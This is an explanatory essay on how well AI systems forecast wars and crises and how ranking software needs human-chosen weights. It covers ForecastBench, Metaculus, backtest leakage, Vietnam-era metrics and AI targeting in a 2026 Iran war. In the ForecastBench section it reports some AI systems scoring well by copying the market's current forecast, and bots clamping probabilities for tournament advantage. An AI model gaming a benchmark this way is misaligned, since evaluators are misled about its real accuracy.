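The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that Northland's ships will leave the reef by Friday:

- They leave: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- They stay: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Researchers average these scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind a leading test of AI forecasters, treats as the score of an uninformed forecast. Forecasters can expect their best Brier score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says so averages 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 100% or hedges at 60% averages 0.20.

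Brier scores depend on the questions as well as the forecaster. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can get a better score than an excellent one with hard questions, so comparisons are most reliable when everyone answers the same questions.

### AI against the best human forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that manages its research. Cassi AI's system, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

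The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half comes from "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These often concern one-off events. In July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

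According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. Superforecasters were still first overall that month with 69.3%, according to Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*. The company's own entry was fourth with 67.7%.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer new ones, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually improve their results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but the institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

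Scores from different months are hard to compare, too. Good Judgment reports that in April superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8. By August, according to *The Copier Line* (2026), the superforecasters' published score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The institute may have revised its estimates of difficulty, or more of the old questions may have resolved. Unless the AI scores fell for the same reason, this drop accounts for part of the AI systems' gain on the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* also reports that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions, which together count as much as 521 dataset questions.

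Some AI systems have scored well on market questions by copying the market's current forecast. When the prompt included that forecast, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the same number for 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it on the rest. Southland's cabinet couldn't rely on this method because its plan to send a frigate was secret, so there would be no public market forecast to copy.

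The forecasting website Metaculus ran a fairer comparison in early 2026, in which people and bots answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters faced a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions. For yes-or-no questions, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities refer to the answer that turned out to be right. The bots averaged −1.25 across all the questions. That is roughly like giving the right answer 59.3% when the professionals gave it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the average had been −20.03, equivalent to 49% against 60%. The 95% interval for the 2026 result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be chance. Individually the humans looked stronger, since nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

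On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster nevertheless thinks AIs are now close to human performance, after doubting it a year earlier.

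Some developers have also made money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. A gambler who repeatedly staked everything on fair coin tosses would reach that total about once in 55,000 attempts, and Kalshi has many more customers than that, so luck could explain the gain. Preseen's good tournament results make skill more likely than luck, but the gain itself is weak evidence of accuracy because it became famous for being exceptional.

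### Political questions on their own

These headline results mix geopolitics with oil prices, company news and disease outbreaks, so an AI could do well overall and still be poor at forecasting wars. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares political forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies, but only six of the events have expert forecasts, which is too few to rank the forecasters.

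Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested conflict alone. In each of 660 cases from 22 countries, the question was whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level, as happened 132 times. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 received only the country's name and the dates. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, received figures on recent violence but not the name of the country. Nemkova's published rates imply roughly these counts:

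| Method | Alarms | Correct alarms | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 660 | 132 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 | 456 | 110 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 273 | 68 | 64 |

Only about 30% of the regression's predictions of escalation were correct, compared with a quarter for the two language models and 20% for always predicting escalation. Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage for their level of violence, such as Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five that occurred there.

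This comparison was unfair to the language models because they had no data on how violent the previous weeks had been. When Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, both models did worse overall. That is stronger evidence of a weakness, although the regression still had fuller and more recent data. Both models date from 2024 and couldn't search the news, so the results don't apply to the systems that win tournaments in 2026. The regression is still a useful minimum standard, and before Southland buys an AI system to warn of escalation, it should check that the system forecasts better than a regression with eleven inputs.

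The ViEWS researchers, who forecast conflict deaths from country-month data, have held two competitions for conflict models. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* concludes that conflicts recur and cluster geographically. Models that capture this do particularly well, even when they use very few variables. This helps with forecasting violence in a country already at war, but it is less useful for the reef, where nobody has died.

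Contestants in the second competition, launched in 2023, had to supply a probability distribution for the number of deaths, which PRIO says better captures the uncertainty. A single-number forecast of 50 deaths might mean that about 50 people will probably die, or that there is a 95% chance of peace and a 5% chance of a battle that kills 1,000. A government would prepare very differently for each.

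The cabinet also needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of shooting if Southland sends the frigate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. About a year later, the experts interviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best humans. Parity on ordinary questions therefore doesn't extend to the frigate question, which matters most at the reef.

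### Rare events

Even a good warning system for war produces mostly false alarms. Take 10,000 country-months, in 50 of which a war begins. A system catches 80% of the wars and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months:

- Wars caught: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- False alarms: 0.05 × 9,950 ≈ 498
- Share of alarms that are right: 40 ÷ 538 ≈ 7%

Catching all 50 wars would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 9%, because the false alarms come from the thousands of peaceful months. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4% to make half the alarms correct.

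An alarm that is right only 7% of the time is still informative. The risk in this example averages 0.5% a month. It is about fifteen times that in months with an alarm and about 0.1% in months without one. Southland could sensibly respond to an alarm by sending extra food to the garrison or assigning more analysts, but firing first would be reckless because 93% of alarms are false.

This warning system picks out 40 of the 50 wars, but its Brier score is only slightly better than that of a forecaster who gives every country-month the average risk of 0.5%. That forecaster scores 0.00498. The system scores 0.00470, less than 6% better, if it forecasts a 7.4% risk when it raises an alarm and 0.1% when it doesn't.

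Scores from small tournaments also don't reliably distinguish good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose each of 100 independent possible attacks has a true probability of 5%. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 1%. The second gets the better Brier score whenever two or fewer attacks occur, which happens about 12% of the time.

Tournament tactics can make low probabilities less accurate. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own analyses and other research, reports that 38% of prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 had a minimum and maximum probability for their forecasts. These limits protect a bot from the huge scoring penalty for a confident mistake. But a bot with a 2% minimum would overstate a 0.5% risk of war fourfold, which is enough to mislead a government comparing dangers.

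### How answers leak into backtests

Live tournaments take months, so developers often rely on backtests, which score forecasts of past events. It is difficult to hide the outcomes of those events from a language model because it may have learned them in training. Any model trained on text from 2025, for example, has processed thousands of accounts of the invasion of Ukraine. Telling the model to ignore what it learned doesn't work. The Metaculus review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to forecast as if they had no information about the outcome.

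Search can also expose a bot to information from after the event. Developers can restrict it to pages dated before the event, but search engines get dates wrong and websites update old pages. For example, an article first published in January may include a link to a headline from March.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed to match superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, but leaked answers could explain its small lead. Its Brier score was 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A system only as good as the superforecasters could gain that lead by knowing the answers to about 3% of the questions. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. The share of questions affected may be higher, because the system can read many results for each one, although a leaked page doesn't always give away the answer. The developers also ran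 a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether their system or market prices were more accurate.

An earlier team reported that its system had narrowly beaten the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions. When a critic informally tested the system on different questions, the result did not hold up. The Metaculus reviewers, who covered work up to May 2026, therefore distrusted all such claims of parity. The results from ForecastBench and Metaculus's spring tournament deserve more weight because the bots forecast events that hadn't happened yet.

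Hindsight can also affect hand-built models. StateSim's tests covered 2004 to 2006, but the programme that commissioned them began later. The experts who described Thailand's politics for the model presumably knew that the army had seized power there in 2006. Even if they tried to ignore this, they may have paid more attention to the generals than they otherwise would have.

### What makes a crisis unfamiliar

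Even when a backtest has no leaks, a good score measures accuracy only on the kinds of cases in the test, and the next crisis may be of another kind. This problem is called distribution shift, and it has several sources in international politics.

The more closely an analyst matches past crises to the current one, the fewer cases remain. A database of 500 crises might include 60 over territory at sea. In 12 of those, one side cut off a garrison, and in two of the 12 the blockading country had a leader as new as Northland's. The analyst can estimate the risk from those two cases, which are far too few for a reliable estimate, or from all 60, which ignores most of what is distinctive about the reef dispute. A statistical model involves the same trade-off, even if its users never see it.

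There are no cases of the worst outcome, a nuclear war between nuclear powers, although such powers have fought one another with conventional weapons. If there have been 30 serious crises between them, and each carried a 9.5% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through all 30 without one. The record is therefore compatible with a risk per crisis anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%, even on the generous assumption that the 30 crises were alike.

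Leaders and weapons also change after a model's training ends. The Metaculus review cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models recent news reduced the loss but did not remove it. A bot can look up who governs Northland today, but it still relies on patterns learned in training to predict what that person will do.

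Some of these changes do more damage than others. The probability of seeing a particular set of conditions together with a particular outcome is the product of two factors:

P(conditions, outcome) = P(conditions) × P(outcome | conditions)

When a crisis combines familiar conditions in a new way, a model can still use past cases to estimate the risk. Suppose 5% of past disputes ended in shooting, or odds of 1 to 19. A blockade triples the odds and an approaching election doubles them, but no past dispute involved both. If the two effects don't influence each other, the model can multiply them to get odds of 6 to 19, or 24%. The estimate could be wrong, since a president might be more cautious about a blockade just before an election.

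Past data can be misleading when an event becomes more or less likely to lead to a given outcome. Suppose collisions between patrol ships have led to shooting only once in 50 cases, because captains had to radio for permission to fire. Northland's navy then secretly orders its captains to fire immediately after any collision. The next collision looks exactly like the earlier ones in the data, so the model still estimates the risk of shooting at 2%, although it is now close to 100%.

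### Forecasts before two wars

Much of the evidence about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was public beforehand, including satellite pictures of Russian troops near the border. The American and British governments warned for weeks that Russia would attack, but French intelligence disagreed. France's chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, later told *Le Monde* that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring Russia enormous losses and that Russia had other options. Russia invaded anyway, and its losses were enormous. The Americans predicted the invasion correctly, but many of their officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

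*AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an article about forecasting tournaments, says Metaculus users anticipated the date of the invasion of Ukraine two weeks early. The article gives no probabilities, so their confidence is hard to judge. Around then, American officials were also saying publicly that an attack could come any day. A model that used only counts of conflict deaths would have given much less warning, because the front in eastern Ukraine was far quieter in 2021 than in 2014 and 2015.

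In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer language models on the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They divided the war's first days into 11 moments and gave the models only news published before each one. At the first moment, on 27 February, they asked the models whether American strikes on Iran were likely and, separately, whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first.

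Most of the models described the crisis as having gone beyond ordinary threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the American military build-up had become too large to reverse without losing credibility, and it gave diplomacy a low probability. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 wrote that President Trump seemed to want "leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake". Gemini described the build-up as genuine preparation for a campaign when asked about strikes, but as pressure for a deal when asked about diplomacy. A cabinet that asked only one of these questions would have received a one-sided and misleading answer.

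Across the whole period, Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of foresight. The researchers picked their moments and questions after the war had begun, so the study includes no crises that subsided, in which a model could have raised a false alarm. The models also seem to have seen news from after the dates they were being tested on. In an answer filed under 28 February, Claude discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. A news page may have changed after its publication date. The researchers had taken unusual care to prevent such leakage, but it may have affected other answers too.

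### Do human experts cope better?

Defenders of AI forecasting can fairly reply that people are also bad at novel cases. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

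In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But this result, like the parity results for AI, comes from a mixture of questions, so it doesn't show how well superforecasters do when the causes of events change.

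Forecasts about AI itself may come closest to such a test. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical challenges, that year. One explanation is that these forecasters start from historical averages and adjust them slightly, which works badly when change is accelerating. Another is that they had a single run of bad luck, since mistakes about AI in different years are closely related. Either way, the human forecasters showed no special ability to spot the break with the past.

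Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are by definition backward-looking. Much of what superforecasters do is also backward-looking, so his argument is stronger for people who can obtain new information. The Americans were right about Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 largely because they had better intelligence. An AI system without that intelligence would have had much the same public evidence as everyone else, whereas an analyst in Southland can telephone a contact in Northland's trade ministry. This is a reason to keep collecting intelligence, but it doesn't show that the analyst would draw better conclusions than the software from the same facts.

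### Can a system tell that a case is unfamiliar?

A forecasting system would be much safer if it could warn users when a case is unlike its training data. For statistical models, programmers can measure how far a new case is from that data. If every past blockade in the data lasted under a month and this one has lasted a year, the software can flag it. This method can detect unusual conditions that the data record, but it would miss Northland's secret firing order because the collision itself looks ordinary.

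Disagreement between models is another possible sign that a forecast is unreliable. If five models trained on different data give probabilities from 3% to 60%, users at least know that the answer depends heavily on the method. Agreement is less reassuring than it may appear, because the models may share blind spots. For example, the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey in spring 2026 all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

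Planners can also ask a language model how confident it is, but Nemkova's results are discouraging. Llama knew least about the conflicts with little news coverage, and it gave the same answer to every question about them. However, the test allowed only yes or no answers, so neither model could express doubt. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that newer forecasting agents are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning, as people are.

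Developers often correct overconfidence with Platt scaling, a formula that adjusts a system's probabilities to fit its past results. If events given 90% have happened only 80% of the time, the formula turns a future 90% into about 80%. In the Metaculus review, this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But the formula's only input is the probability, so it corrects every 90% forecast by the same amount. A forecast about the first naval clash between two particular countries gets the same correction as one about an oil price, even though it needs a larger one.

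Current systems can therefore detect some unfamiliar situations, mainly those where the inputs are unusual or different methods disagree. There is little evidence that they can detect a change in causal relationships before its effects appear. If Northland changes its firing orders, Southland will probably learn of it from an informant, an intercepted message or the first collision.

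## Disagreement about what counts as success

Even if Southland's cabinet knew exactly what would follow from each of its options, it would still have to decide which result it preferred. Software that ranks options needs someone to specify those preferences in its objective function. A delivery company can do so easily, because it wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time, and its own records show whether they did. Southland's cabinet wants to keep the reef, hold its alliance together and avoid deaths, but its members have never agreed how much of one aim they would give up for another. Some would rather not say, and any answers may change once shooting starts.

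### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Lindsay explain why better software makes this problem more pressing. They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech summarises as data about a situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When a product gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink. Cheaper prediction therefore makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

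Southland's ministers can compare two options in an afternoon. If software forecasts the results of 50 options, there are 1,225 pairs to compare, and the ministers will want a formula to do it for them. To write the formula, somebody has to state what makes one result better than another. The ministers could avoid doing that while they had only two options to argue about.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether the data are good and the judgement is clear. Software can take over tasks that meet both conditions, as much of logistics does. If the data are good but the judgement is difficult, people have to work alongside the machine. If an organisation knows what it wants but the data are poor, they call handing the task to software premature automation. High-level strategy usually meets neither condition, so they leave it to people. They expect wars fought with AI to involve a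 lot of uncertainty and organisational friction, and conclude that relying on AI makes the human part of war more important.

They treat judgement as something that people supply. Language models complicate this because a model will rank the options even if nobody has specified what it should value. The ranking then depends on values the model acquired in training, so the developer has in effect supplied the judgement, probably without considering a standoff like this one.

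### Two options and one weight

Southland's cabinet is choosing between option A, sending a frigate alone to escort the supply boat, and option B, waiting for a joint patrol with its allies. Analysts score both from 0 to 100 on coercion, meaning pressure on Northland to give way, and on alliance cohesion. A scores 80 on coercion and 30 on cohesion. B scores 40 and 75. The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

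| Weight on coercion | Weight on cohesion | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 |

Both rows use the same facts about Northland and the same forecasts. If w is the weight on coercion, A scores 30 + 50w and B scores 75 − 35w, so they tie when w is about 0.53. Better intelligence could show that A deserves 75 for coercion instead of 80, which would move the tie to about 0.56, but no amount of intelligence about Northland can determine what weight the ministers should give to coercion.

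The weights also mean little until somebody defines the scales. Suppose the analysts first set 0 on the cohesion scale at "a bitter public quarrel between allies". A colleague objects that the worst case is the end of the alliance, so they set 0 there instead. A bitter quarrel now scores 50, and every old score x becomes 50 + x/2. A's cohesion score rises to 65 and B's to 87.5. With equal weights A now wins by 72.5 to 63.75, although the ministers' views and weights haven't changed. Decision analysts try to prevent this by asking how much a move from the bottom to the top of one scale is worth compared with the same move on another, rather than which aim is "more important" in general.

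Adding up weighted scores is itself a political choice, because it lets enough coercion make up for any damage to the alliance. Ministers may believe that the alliance would collapse if cohesion fell below 45, and that any option scoring under 50 for coercion would fail. Neither A nor B passes both tests. Option C, asking a neutral country to deliver the food, scores 55 and 50 and passes. Cabinets often settle on compromises of this kind because everyone can accept them. But the weighted sum never ranks C first, whatever the weights, because either A or B always scores higher.

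### Who sets the weights

Suppose the defence ministry would put a weight of 0.7 on coercion, the foreign ministry 0.5 and the finance ministry 0.4. Their average is 0.533, just above the point where the options tie, so a system that averages the weights recommends the frigate. If the ministries vote instead, the joint patrol wins by two to one. Both methods look fair, but the choice between them decides the result. The foreign ministry could also misreport its weight as 0.3, which would pull the average down to 0.467 and give it the patrol it wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions in every case.

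The allies would presumably care more about cohesion than any of these ministries would. Parliament might insist on a criterion that the analysts left out, such as the lives of the garrison. Whether either can influence the priorities depends on when the government consults them. Kellman and Amiri (2026) report that President Trump began the 2026 war with Iran without first seeking the support of Congress or America's allies, so neither could argue about priorities until the bombing had started.

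The software needs weights even if no politician sets them. A vendor may ship it with equal weights because they look neutral, but in the reef example equal weights put the joint patrol first. In NSI's Arctic wargame, the designers chose the weights and the escalation penalty. Few ministers would see such settings, let alone debate them.

A system would have few past decisions from which to learn a government's weights, because a cabinet rarely faces a standoff. Companies that predict which applications a manager would approve have more data, since a manager may decide thousands of cases a year. If Southland chose a joint patrol over a lone frigate in an identical dispute ten years ago, that would show only that its weight on coercion was then below 0.53, and the government has probably changed since. It may also have chosen the patrol because its only frigate was in dry dock.

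### Vague aims

Governments often have good reasons not to state their priorities. In November 1967 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 242, which called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text doesn't say whether this means all the territories, so governments that disagreed on this point could all vote for it. A precise text would probably have failed. Governments can also use ambiguity to influence an opponent. The United States has for decades avoided saying definitely whether it would defend Taiwan, partly to deter China from attacking and partly to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence.

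Software that ranks options needs a number that such policies deliberately leave out. Once the number exists, an opponent can try to steal it. Say Northland learns that Southland's cabinet gives coercion a weight of 0.55. At that weight, the frigate beats the joint patrol by 57.5 to 55.75. Northland can work out that the joint patrol will overtake the frigate if the frigate's cohesion score falls from 30 to 26, so it only needs to persuade one nervous ally to complain about the frigate. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of contest, because a rival that can't match an opponent's predictions can still attack its data or its judgement. In the subtitle of an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they described human judgement as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

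### Aims that change during a war

The United States changed its stated aims in the war with Iran within days. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) reports that when the bombing began on 28 February 2026, Trump promised to continue until there was peace throughout the Middle East and the world. The same day, he told Iranians to take over their government, according to a timeline in The News. He soon said, however, that the war was not about regime change. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the following Monday, after criticism that the aims were unclear, he and his aides listed four military objectives.

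The administration disputes that it kept changing its mind. A White House official told NOTUS that it had clearly outlined its goals: to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and the means of making them, demolish its navy, end its ability to arm proxies, and prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. These goals match the list from the war's third day fairly well. But without weights, the list can't be used to rank options when the goals conflict. For example, a raid to seize nuclear material would use aircraft that could be hunting missile launchers.

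Iran also changed the list of American goals by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz in response to the attack. About 20% of the world's oil had passed through the strait. NDTV's *6 Months Into Iran War, Hormuz Is Now US' Top Concern* reports that reopening it had become one of the main American goals six months into the war, though it was not among Trump's original objectives. An objective function written in February from the stated aims would have given no points for an open strait, so it could have ranked an option highly even if that option made a closure almost certain.

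Changing an aim during a war can be sensible, since governments learn what they can achieve and what they must give up to achieve it. But it makes a decision-support system hard to judge. If the system picked the best options for destroying missiles and the government later decides that oil prices matter more, the system's critics and its vendor can both cite evidence for their view.

### What the Americans counted in Vietnam

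When an aim is vague or disputed, officials tend to measure something related that they can count. The American effort to measure progress in Vietnam is the classic case. In January 1967 the US command introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators of security and development. The grades ran from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate letter for hamlets under Viet Cong control. A computer combined the grades into maps and national percentages.

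At the end of 1967, the system rated about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population as living in relatively secure places. The Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks on cities and towns across the country, began a few weeks later. The grades measured conditions in the hamlets and did not reveal that the enemy was preparing to attack the cities. Advisers also had reason to grade generously, because a district that never improved reflected badly on them.

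The Americans revised the system in 1970. Advisers now answered a longer list of factual questions, and a computer in Saigon turned their answers into grades using weights the advisers weren't shown. This made the grades harder to inflate, but it also meant that the people who knew the hamlets best couldn't challenge the weights. In the early 1970s the system classed more than 90% of the population as relatively secure. But South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion with tanks and artillery, after American troops had left and Congress had cut aid. The grades may have been roughly right about the villages, but the country's survival also depended on other things.

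The data contained the information needed to question the American air campaign while it was under way. In 2011 the political scientists Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas used them to study what happened to hamlets after bombing, and found that bombing tended to shift control towards the Viet Cong.

Body counts did more harm. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the count became a main measure of progress and of an officer's performance. This gave units an incentive to exaggerate and to count dead civilians as fighters. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977), about six in ten said the counts were often inflated.

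The strategy would have failed even if the body counts had been accurate. About 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year. Pentagon analysts found that the communist side started most of the fighting, so it could reduce its losses by fighting less whenever they became too heavy. The count could rise for years without bringing the Americans closer to their aim of making the North Vietnamese government willing to give up.

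### The count in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, with help from the Maven Smart System. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders.

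Maven suggested hundreds of targets and ordered them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which relays reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian. How important a target is depends on the aim. A missile factory belongs near the top of the list if the aim is to disarm Iran, a police headquarters if the aim is to bring down its government, and a store of sea mines if the aim is to keep tankers moving. On the first day of the war, Trump publicly endorsed the first two aims or something close to them, and the third didn't yet seem necessary.

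Nine months later, the war was hard to describe as a victory. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled despite a memorandum both governments signed in June, and that the two were still exchanging strikes, though at a lower level than in the spring. In early December a senior Iranian official declared that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near it between 1 and 27 November, and oil cost well over 30% more than before the war. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported these figures, along with the American view that the shipping lanes were open and Gulf oil exports had rebounded.

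A simple calculation shows how the strait could remain contested after 13,000 strikes. Suppose Iran began with 1,000 weapons that could hit a ship, and the bombing destroyed 90% of them. That would be a great success if the aim was to destroy weapons, but the remaining 100 would still allow 19 attacks a month for about five months, even if Iran built no more. Shipowners and insurers respond to the risk that even one tanker will be hit, so destroying the last few weapons can affect the oil price more than destroying the first several hundred.

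Even the percentage of Iran's weapons destroyed was uncertain. NDTV reports that Trump put it at 90% of missiles and launchers in late March and at 82% of missiles in mid-May. According to UNIAN's *У США закінчуються цілі для ударів в Ірані*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico, American intelligence believed that Iran had kept up to half of its launchers and drones. The estimates may cover different things, since a launcher buried in a collapsed tunnel is unusable but not destroyed. In the UNIAN article, a Pentagon official describes the prospect of striking less and less valuable targets while Iran's Revolutionary Guards tighten their hold on the government.

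In July, Cooper told Washington that the target list had mostly run out. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, presents this as the list of designated targets in Iran. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) describes a narrower list, for a two-week campaign against Iran's ability to attack ships. The narrower version is in one way more telling, because that campaign used up most of its targets, yet by Kpler's count attacks on ships in November were at their highest level since May.

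The administration has since turned to a naval blockade of Iran, and by early December the navy had redirected 163 vessels. Trump cites the blockade's effectiveness as a reason he needs neither a deal nor more bombing. Blocking exports is closer to a political result than striking targets, because it deprives the Iranian government of money it needs. But nobody can tell from the number of redirected vessels whether the pressure will make Iran accept terms.

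### Did AI betray the war?

O'Connor's headline blames AI, but his sources mostly don't. Former officials told him that the systems largely did what they had been programmed to do. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, said that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, these systems don't address the bigger question of whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and leaders have confused speed and scale with winning.

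If Feldstein is right, nobody had assigned the software the task at which, according to the headline, it failed. Lindsay had made a similar point in the war's second week, writing in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

AI may still deserve part of the blame. Reports link it to mistakes such as the strike on a school in Minab. Fast targeting may also have tempted leaders to treat the pace of strikes as progress. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, accuses the US Air Force of an obsession with tempo and describes an ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the 38-day total would have taken 13 hours. But he also writes that strategic air power failed "yet again", and the earlier failures happened without modern AI. Westmoreland's staff also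 confused a count with an aim before language models existed.

Judgments of how badly the war went also depend on the weight given to each goal. Cooper claims success by military objectives. Turse, writing for The Intercept, a critical outlet, finds that the United States has fallen short on every aim. NDTV's review falls between them, finding tactical success against Iran's forces but other key goals unmet, including control of about 440 kg of enriched uranium. The dispute is partly about wording, since bombing can degrade a missile force without destroying it, and partly about which results matter. O'Connor reports that Trump and his vice president have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeat in November's midterm elections, an effect that military target lists do not cover.

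The evidence for the bigger accusation, that AI shaped the decision to go to war, is very weak. VPK.name's *Что пошло не так с разработанным ИИ планом войны в Иране*, an article on a Russian military news site, asserts that AI designed the war plan but cites no document or named source. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, repeats an unnamed diplomat's guess that the United States "presumably" used AI in its strategy. The better-sourced accounts describe AI finding targets and passing on intelligence. War planning is secret, so an official could have consulted a chatbot about Iran's likely response, but nobody has publicly shown that one did.

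### The case for written weights

Supporters of formal scoring can reply that staff papers also contain weights but leave them unstated. A paper that recommends the frigate "on balance" implies a weight on coercion above 0.53, but a minister can't see the number or ask who chose it. If the weights were written down, the defence and foreign ministries could see that they agree about Northland but disagree about the alliance, and stop arguing over intelligence reports that didn't cause the dispute.

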